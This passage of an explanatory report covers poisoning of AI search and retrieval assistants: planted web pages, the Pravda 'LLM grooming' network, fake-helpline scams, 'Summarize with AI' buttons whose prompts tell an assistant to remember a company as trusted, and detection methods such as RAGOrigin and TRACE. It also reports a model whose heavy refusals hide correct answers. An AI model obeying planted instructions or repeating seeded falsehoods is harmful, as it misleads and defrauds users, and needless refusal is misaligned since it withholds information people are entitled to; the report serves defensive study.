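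The speed is strong evidence for retrieval, since no company trains and releases a new model overnight. The target was also easy, because presumably no other page discussed Germain's hot-dog eating, so there was nothing to contradict his article and nothing for it to suppress. Some of the chatbots said the claim might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the article saying that it was not satire, and Futurism says this seemed to work. The chatbots had apparently judged whether the page was serious from its wording, which its author controls.

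Two accounts from October 2026 suggest that the weakness remains. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. A list of recommendations has few places, so an invented brand may push a real one out. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. The made-up concept may have done better because it had no competing pages.

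By May 2026, Google had changed its spam policy to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers, and it described the change as a clarification of existing rules. Ticong, citing the BBC, reports that people have used similar tactics to promote medical supplements and retirement-related financial information, where a false answer could do much more damage.

### The Pravda network

The most studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). They rejected the stories 48% of the time and gave inconclusive answers 18% of the time (The Decoder,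 *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*).

Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the network writes more for AI systems than for human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming. The term covers planted articles that enter a model's training data and those that a chatbot finds when it searches the web. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*, so retrieval played some part. The Decoder later reported that Copilot had stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 and had begun citing its posts on VK, a Russian social network, instead. That also points to retrieval, and it shows that blocking known addresses achieves little when the same text is available elsewhere.

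The network's material also reaches sites that readers trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's pages among Wikipedia's source links and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. An assistant that searched only well-known sites could still pick up some of the network's claims this way.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's explanation. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites when asked about a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support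 a false claim.

Whether the chatbots cited Pravda sites depended on how obscure the question was. They cited them in 20 of 160 answers about very specific claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia, and in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's own questions. They cited them in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question.

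This is fair evidence against a broad effect on the models, but it comes from only 13 questions, and asking each one 32 times doesn't add to the number of claims tested. Both explanations can also be true, since seeding puts the false page there and the data void leaves the retriever with nothing better to find. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target particular voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because its sites mostly copy and translate other pro-Kremlin material regardless of whether Western media have covered the subject. The effect on someone who reads the false answer is the same whether or not the publisher intended it.

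Data voids are a weaker explanation for why assistants cite Russian state media in general. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers that four assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented topics, and the Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations. The rate did not rise before the election, so the study mainly attributes the citations to how the assistants retrieve sources, not to a coordinated operation.

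Most of the answers in that study were factual, and their links lead to the outlets that the assistants used, so the citations are neither evidence of misinformation nor false attributions. But the answers don't tell the reader whose outlets they are. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the text, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*.

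### Why the audits disagree

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The think tank Demos found less resistance in 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the study, reports that about one answer in six supported the claims and another 31% used them without mentioning their source.

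The worst results come from an audit that sought out data voids. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies disinformation websites, commissioned questions about claims that appear on pro-Kremlin sites and almost nowhere else. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

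| Audit | Answers | Repeated or supported the falsehood | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, Pravda stories | Not given | 33% | 48% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, Pravda stories | 416 | 5% | Not given |
| Demos, one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% | 52% |
| NPR, recent state propaganda | 180 | Not given | About 75% |
| GDI, data voids, Claude | 128 | 20% as fact | Not given |
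| GDI, data voids, Mistral | 128 | 34% as fact | Not given |

The tests used different models and scoring rules, so the table can't show whether chatbots have improved. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the difference in results. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story in the NPR test, and the chatbots could retrieve such articles if they were online, whereas the claims in the GDI test had little or no mainstream coverage. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

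One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes and named the Russian defence ministry as the source. Claude also reported the ministry's claim, but said that it had found only Russian state media reports and could not confirm them. Neither answer is a false attribution, because the ministry did make the claim.

GDI also tested something close to source deletion on a live product. It blocked Claude from retrieving pages from 191 listed sites and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the block. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims may also have appeared on sites missing from the list, or Claude may have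 accepted the premise of the question. The sample is too small to settle this, but the results don't support the remedy that GDI proposes.

Answers also vary from run to run. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from a flat statement that Russia had taken the village to a reply that there was no evidence of it. A difference between one answer before a change to the sources and one answer after it would therefore be weak evidence that the change was the cause.

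The clearest example of false attribution in a propaganda campaign comes from the NPR test. Researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. It replied that the claim came from a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not warn until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. As with the deadline falsely credited to the finance director, a reader could find the error only by checking the supposed source, in this case the magazine's own articles.

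### Scams and promotion

In a campaign that the firm Vigilance Security named Dark Sourcery, criminals publish posts, PDFs, reviews and help pages that contain false contact details for real companies. A user who asks a chatbot for customer support may then receive the criminals' phone number. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* describes a false helpline for HP printers and similar cases involving banks and airlines, and mentions reports that callers had their payment details stolen.

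As in Bargury's demonstration, the harm is a false detail credited to a trusted company. Some of the planted text was on the sites of universities and public institutions, so preferring reputable domains would not have kept it out. The count of 374 affected companies is Vigilance Security's own, and nobody yet knows how many people received a false number.

Podqi, a firm that protects brands from counterfeiters, examined 6,795 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about where to buy 151 brands (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper against it. Some chatbots also falsely presented regional shops as belonging to brands that have no official shop in that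 country.

Companies with real products also try to influence assistants, sometimes without altering any corpus. Microsoft (2026) studied links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 prompts from 31 companies that were meant to make an assistant favour those companies. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in, instructing it to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

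If this works, the instruction is saved in the assistant's memory and can affect later conversations. Removing a document from the index would not undo it, and source deletion would not find it. Microsoft counted attempts, not biased answers, and says their effectiveness varied by product and over time. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a parent asks whether a game is safe for a child and gets an answer that leaves out the game's unmoderated chat, which would be suppression.

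### Errors with no attacker

Some of the bad shopping advice probably had no attacker behind it. Podqi flagged 718 risky domains, and 367 of them were merely inactive, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. An old page may keep recommending a shop after it has closed. If a scammer later registers the shop's abandoned domain, the page becomes dangerous even though nobody has edited it. Lawfare makes a similar distinction in propaganda cases between deliberate seeding and chatbots that pick up a story because it has already spread widely.

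Citations can also be wrong when no source has been corrupted. A study from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims had no citation, so the rate of false attribution must be lower than one in nine. Onweller and colleagues measured higher rates in research reports written by AI.

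These background rates make poisoning hard to recognise from outside. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's citations are wrong for ordinary reasons and that poisoning corrupts another one in 1,000. Among 10,000 citations, about 1,000 would be ordinary errors and 10 would be caused by poisoning. Any given wrong citation would therefore have about a 1% chance of being the result of an attack.

### Why suppression is almost missing from the record

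Propaganda investigators count how often chatbots repeat a known falsehood. To find suppression, they would need a list of the facts that each answer ought to contain, and none of these audits of live products used one. They would also need to know what the assistant would have said without the planted text, which Shafran and colleagues could establish in the laboratory by removing the planted document. A journalist who tests ChatGPT can't remove a page from the web, or see which pages the system retrieved and ignored.

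Suppression is also harder to demonstrate. Germain could plant his article because a false hot-dog title harms nobody, but an equivalent test would have to hide true and useful information from real users.

The NPR results hint that omissions do occur. AI summaries in search engines failed to challenge falsehoods more often than ordinary search results did. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood, so in some cases an accurate link was probably on the page while the summary above it gave only the false version. The comparison is rough, because summaries did not appear for every question, and NPR did not test whether the false pages caused the omission. Landymore reports that scam sites in Podqi's study most often crowded out smaller brands, which is another hint of omission.

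Part of the gap may be real. The most successful campaigns worked in data voids, where there is little legitimate material to suppress. Hiding a well-documented fact requires outranking many accurate pages or making the model ignore them, and a propagandist or scammer can often get what they want without that effort. A company that wants a rival or a safety warning to disappear from an answer has a stronger incentive. Poor visibility still better explains the near-total absence of cases, because these audits would have missed suppression even if it were common.

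## Which checks catch which harm, and at what cost?

Unlike an outside auditor of ChatGPT, an operator can see in the system's log which documents the retriever returned, and can remove any of them and ask the question again. But each check finds only some of the harms, and most need extra model runs. The table shows how much computation each check adds per answer for a system that retrieves five documents ($k = 5$).

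| Harm | What the reader sees | What the log shows | Main check | What the check misses | Extra model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression by displacement | An answer that looks complete | The missing document is not in the top-k | Retrieve more documents, or search for missing topics | Material that the new search doesn't reach | 1 for a larger $k$, 250–500 for a full search |
| Suppression by disregard | An answer that looks complete | The missing document is in the top-k | Compare the answer with facts in the retrieved documents | Most omissions, in the tests so far | 2 or more |
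| Suppression by refusal or vagueness | No useful answer | Genuine documents beside a planted one | Source deletion | Planted documents that back each other up | 5 |
| Misinformation generation | A confident false answer | Planted documents in the top-k | Compare with a source the attacker can't edit | Facts that no such source contains | 0 or 1 |
| False source attribution | A false claim with a trusted link | The cited document lacks the claim | Support check | A cited source that happens to agree | 1 per citation |

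Guo's faster version of source deletion could reduce the number of runs for five documents from six to three, counting the original answer, but it catches fewer false attributions.

### Why no single check is enough

Each check compares the answer with one thing, so it finds only the faults which that comparison reveals. The reply "30 days" with a link to the planted page passes a groundedness check, a support check and source deletion, because the page states that deadline and caused the model to give it. Only a comparison with something the attacker can't alter can expose the error. The reply "60 days" with a link to the finance policy passes that comparison too, because it contains nothing false, even if planted pages have pushed the rule on sick leave out of the retrieved results.

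Test questions with known answers come closest to catching all three harms, because an operator can record the correct deadline, the exceptions and the right source for each question.

Running every check on every answer produces more false alarms. If four independent checks each raise a false alarm on 6.4% of good answers, about 23% of good answers will trigger at least one.

### One poisoned question, from cheap checks to expensive ones

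Suppose the assistant retrieves three planted pages along with the finance policy and the expenses FAQ. It replies that staff have 30 days to claim travel expenses and links to the finance policy, so all three harms are present. The policy mentions 30 days only once, in a rule about hotel refunds.

| Check | Extra model runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the link | 0 | It works and leads to the policy |
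| Search the policy for "30 days" | 0 | Found, in the rule on hotel refunds |
| Look up last month's answer to the same question | 0 | It was 60 days |
| Look up when each retrieved document was created | 0 | One account created three of them this week |
| Ask a model whether the policy supports the claim | 1 | No, the policy gives 60 days |
| Retrieve eight documents instead of five | 1 | The rule on sick leave appears |
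| Remove the three new pages and search again | 1 | The answer is 60 days, with the rule on sick leave |

An operator who only wants to protect the reader can stop at the support check and withhold the answer. Finding the planted pages takes longer. Because those pages agree with each other, source deletion alone might have to try every group of one, two or three documents, which takes $5 + 10 + 10 = 25$ runs. The creation dates narrow the search to one group, which takes one run to test. A vote among the documents would take five runs and give the wrong deadline.

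If the assistant refuses to answer instead, the operator can go straight from last month's answer and the creation dates to source deletion.

None of these steps proves that 30 days is wrong. Every result in the table could be the same if the firm had really shortened its deadline this week and published three pages about it before updating the policy, so someone still has to ask the finance department.

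### How rarity affects the alarms

Bad answers are probably rare, which makes most alarms false even when a check is fairly accurate. At its best, Guo's source-deletion detector caught 77% of false attributions and raised false alarms on 6.4% of answers. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 100,000 answers contain a false attribution. The detector would catch 77 of them and raise about 6,400 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real would be

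$$\frac{0.77 \times 100}{0.77 \times 100 + 0.064 \times 99{,}900} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1%. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need about 540 hours, or seven hours for every real case. The system would also need 500,000 extra model runs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

Those are the detector's rates against explicit instructions. At its rates against natural prose, it would raise 46 real alarms and about 15,200 false ones, so only 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

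The same detector is much more useful on answers that already look suspicious. An alarm multiplies the odds that an answer is bad by

$$\frac{0.77}{0.064} \approx 12$$

Among all answers, an alarm raises the odds that an answer is bad from 1:999 to about 1:83, which still means about 83 false alarms for every real one. If the operator runs the detector only on 400 suspicious answers, a quarter of which are bad, an alarm raises the odds from 1:3 to 4:1. The detector then gives 77 real alarms and 19 false ones. This assumes that its error rates are the same for suspicious answers, which nobody has tested.

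Blanket screening therefore makes sense only when a false alarm does little damage. Blocking every flagged answer would withhold 83 good answers for each bad one. Guo's alternative is to answer again without the most influential document. This did little damage in tests with no attack, leaving the reference model's accuracy at 46% on one set of questions and lowering it from 57% to 56% on the other. Those scores cover only short final answers, so they wouldn't show the loss of a detail such as the sick-leave rule.

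Targeted investigation needs a way to find suspicious answers. Users may report a deadline they know is wrong, but they are unlikely to report a rule that the answer left out or a bad citation they never opened. An operator can also look for answers that changed recently or that rely on new documents, and neither check requires running a model. Random sampling is a weak substitute. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no bad answers.

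### When a remedy for one harm causes another

The stress test by Sung and colleagues showed that a strict filter can remove the documents it is meant to protect. A cautious model can have a similar effect. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) ran five poisoning attacks against six models. The table gives the results for three of the models, with ranges covering all five attacks and two sets of questions.

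| Model | Declined to answer | Gave a planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0–3% | 51–95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21–49% | 32–57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88–97% | 3–10% |

GPT-5 mini rarely repeated a falsehood, but it also rarely gave an answer. An attacker would usually fail to convince people of a false 30-day deadline through this model, but would usually succeed in hiding the real 60-day one. The figures come only from poisoned questions, so the model might have declined some of them even without an attack.

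A rule to refuse whenever documents conflict would make suppression even easier. Eve could then deny Bob the true sales figures with a plain forgery, without adding any instruction. One false document could block answers on a whole topic, as happened with the report Eve described as confidential.

Showing both versions with their sources is usually better, though Bob then sees the false figures too. Where a wrong choice could injure someone, as with a drug dose, refusal may be safer. The refusal should name the conflicting documents so that someone can resolve the conflict.

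Attempts to improve citations can also backfire, as Guo's request for a source for every claim seems to have done. Guo warns about tools that repair a citation by choosing the retrieved document most similar to the claim. If the "30 days" reply cites the finance policy, such a tool would probably change the citation to a planted page. The attribution would then be accurate and the reply would pass a support check, but the deadline would still be false.

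### Finding the responsible documents with RAGOrigin

After a bad answer, the operator needs to find all the related planted documents, including any that the system didn't retrieve. If three planted pages fill the top places and a fourth ranks just below them, deleting only the three lets the fourth move up.

Tran and colleagues sort tracing methods by what they identify. ContextCite and similar methods look for the parts of the prompt that support a statement, while others look for whole documents. RAGOrigin, a method of the second kind from Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

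1. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into batches of $k$ texts.
2. A model answers the question from each batch in turn. The search stops when only half of the batches so far have produced the wrong answer.
3. Each text $u$ in those batches gets three scores: its similarity to the question (ES), how well it helps a small language model predict the question (SC), and how probable it makes the wrong answer when the model reads it alone (GC).
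4. The method puts the scores on a common scale, shown by the bars below, and averages them.
5. A clustering algorithm splits the texts into two groups, and the method flags the group with the higher average.

The combined score is

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

In the expenses example, the first batch contains the three planted pages and produces "30 days", while the second contains only genuine pages and does not. Half of the batches have now produced the wrong answer, so the search stops at ten texts.

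The researchers planted five texts per question and collected 100 successful attacks of each type. The table gives results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG, which plants false answers, and for jamming, which causes refusals. "Flagged" is the share of genuine texts that a method wrongly identified as planted, and "missed" is the share of planted texts it failed to identify.

| Method | PoisonedRAG, flagged | PoisonedRAG, missed | Jamming, flagged | Jamming, missed |
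|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Support for the wrong answer (SELF-RAG) | 85% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Separate answers (RobustRAG) | 40% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| A language model as judge (RAGForensics) | 5% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| ContextCite | 28% | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| AttriBoT | 32% | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| RAGOrigin | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Across nine attacks and five collections, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. Deleting the flagged texts cut the attack success rate to 1% or less. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees. RAGForensics did well on false answers, but text in the jamming documents misled its judge. After the operator deleted the texts RAGForensics had flagged, jamming still worked on 68% of the questions.

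Zhang and colleagues say ContextCite and AttriBoT performed poorly because each relies on a single measure. The presence of five planted texts probably contributed too. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one text, and the answer may barely change if the other four still support it. RAGOrigin avoids this problem by testing the effect of each text alone. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ContextCite, which was built to show what supports a statement, not to separate planted texts from genuine ones.

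Even with a low error rate, RAGOrigin could flag the finance policy, and deleting it would remove the correct answer. The policy is close to the question and predicts it well, so it scores high on two of RAGOrigin's three measures. When the researchers removed all texts with the correct answer from the corpus, the share of genuine texts flagged fell to zero for every attack, which suggests that documents like the policy are the ones at risk. Someone should therefore read the flagged documents before deleting them.

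RAGOrigin also assumes that there are poisoned documents to find. Its clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, even if the model simply made a mistake. RAGOrigin proposes asking the model the same question without any documents and attributing the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This test identified 97% of ordinary errors. The test would work less well for private facts. A model that misread the hotel refund rule could not give "30 days" without the documents, so the mistake would look like poisoning.

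The method also depends on honest reports. An attacker could report the correct "60 days" reply as an error, and RAGOrigin would then probably identify the finance policy and the FAQ as responsible. If an operator deleted those documents automatically, the attacker would have succeeded in suppressing correct information, so the researchers recommend human review.

### Tracing a repeated answer by token influence

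RAGOrigin needs to know the wrong answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which looks for a planted answer before the system replies. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the probability of a stock phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $y$ is the stock phrase, the influence of the token is

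$$\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \right\rVert_2$$

which is large if a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the probability of the phrase.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps any word or phrase that recurs in enough documents, then repeats the measurement with that phrase in place of the stock phrase. If influential tokens again recur across documents, it raises an alarm. With three planted pages, the phrase "30 days" could trigger an alarm if the threshold is three documents but not if it is four.

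In tests with five planted documents per question, TRACE's most sensitive setting detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all of the six models. A balanced setting detected 88% on average, with false alarms on 13% of clean questions, and a stricter one reduced false alarms to about 8%. TRACE took about one second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on a third model, and was faster than RAGForensics on all three.

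TRACE's central assumption is that agreement among documents is suspicious. The false alarm rate of its balanced setting rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer. A firm that states its expenses deadline consistently on many pages would therefore get more false alarms, although the same consistency makes a vote among documents safer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish true agreement from false.

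The researchers also place attacks with a single planted document outside TRACE's scope, which excludes some of the most effective attacks on recent models. TRACE needs access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a commercial model usually can't run it. If 100 of 100,000 questions were poisoned, the balanced setting would produce 88 real alarms and about 13,000 false ones. The researchers recommend TRACE only as a screen before further checks.

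### Removing a sentence instead of a document

Sometimes an attacker changes one sentence in a genuine document. If someone altered the deadline in the finance policy, deleting the policy would remove the false deadline but also every other rule in it.

RAGCharacter, Cui and Liu's tool, looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It first hides the place where the wrong answer appears and runs the same prompt again. If the wrong answer persists, it hides up to five chunks one at a time, then up to five sentences in the most influential chunk, then up to twelve phrases, and then narrows down the best phrase. It can repeat this for up to three rounds, so a difficult case may need dozens of model runs.

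The researchers scored how well the marked text matched the planted text, with 1 as a perfect match. RAGCharacter averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. RAGOrigin and RAGForensics scored below 0.35 on both, largely because they flag whole passages. Versions of these two adapted to mark shorter spans did better, at 0.28 to 0.82, but still averaged below RAGCharacter for every attack. By default, RAGCharacter starts from words that appear in both the answer and a retrieved document, so it is less suited to refusals and vague answers.

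### Logs, document histories and the index

A tracing tool that searches the current corpus can't find a page that the attacker has already deleted. RAGOrigin still worked after the researchers added ten relevant texts per question between the bad answer and the investigation, but that test left the planted texts in place. A log solves this problem if it keeps the text as well as the titles. Cui and Liu record:

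- the retrieved chunks, with their identifiers and ranks
- the chunks that went into the prompt
- the full prompt and the answer
- the position of each chunk in the prompt

Logging each prompt with its retrieved passages needs no extra model runs. The operator can later replay the original prompt with one passage removed, even if the corpus has since changed. After identifying a planted page, the operator can also use the log to find everyone who received an answer based on it. If 50 employees read about a false 30-day deadline, the firm can send all of them a correction.

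The log creates a risk because it keeps confidential text after the owner has deleted the original. It needs access rules at least as strict as those for the documents, and a limit on how long the firm keeps entries.

Document histories show who created or changed each file, when, and what it contained before. The operator in the example used them to learn that one account had created all three planted pages. If someone has altered the finance policy, the operator can restore the previous version. But a history identifies only the account, which an attacker may have stolen. The account may also belong to someone honest, such as Bob, who pasted Copilot's false sales figures into a planning document. Many websites don't publish their histories, so the operator may have to save a copy of a page at each visit.

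Deleting a planted page protects no one until the system stops using its stored copy. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that Copilot's compliance check, which examined each answer before Bob saw it, did not test whether the information came from a deleted file. An operator could add this test by looking up each retrieved document in the live folder and dropping any that no longer exist. The test needs no model run and works even when the index is out of date.

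Faster indexing removes planted pages sooner, but it also lets new ones in sooner. A firm could process deletions immediately and hold new documents for review, but genuine updates would then arrive late. If the deadline changes to 45 days on Monday and the review takes until Wednesday, the assistant will give employees the wrong deadline for two days.
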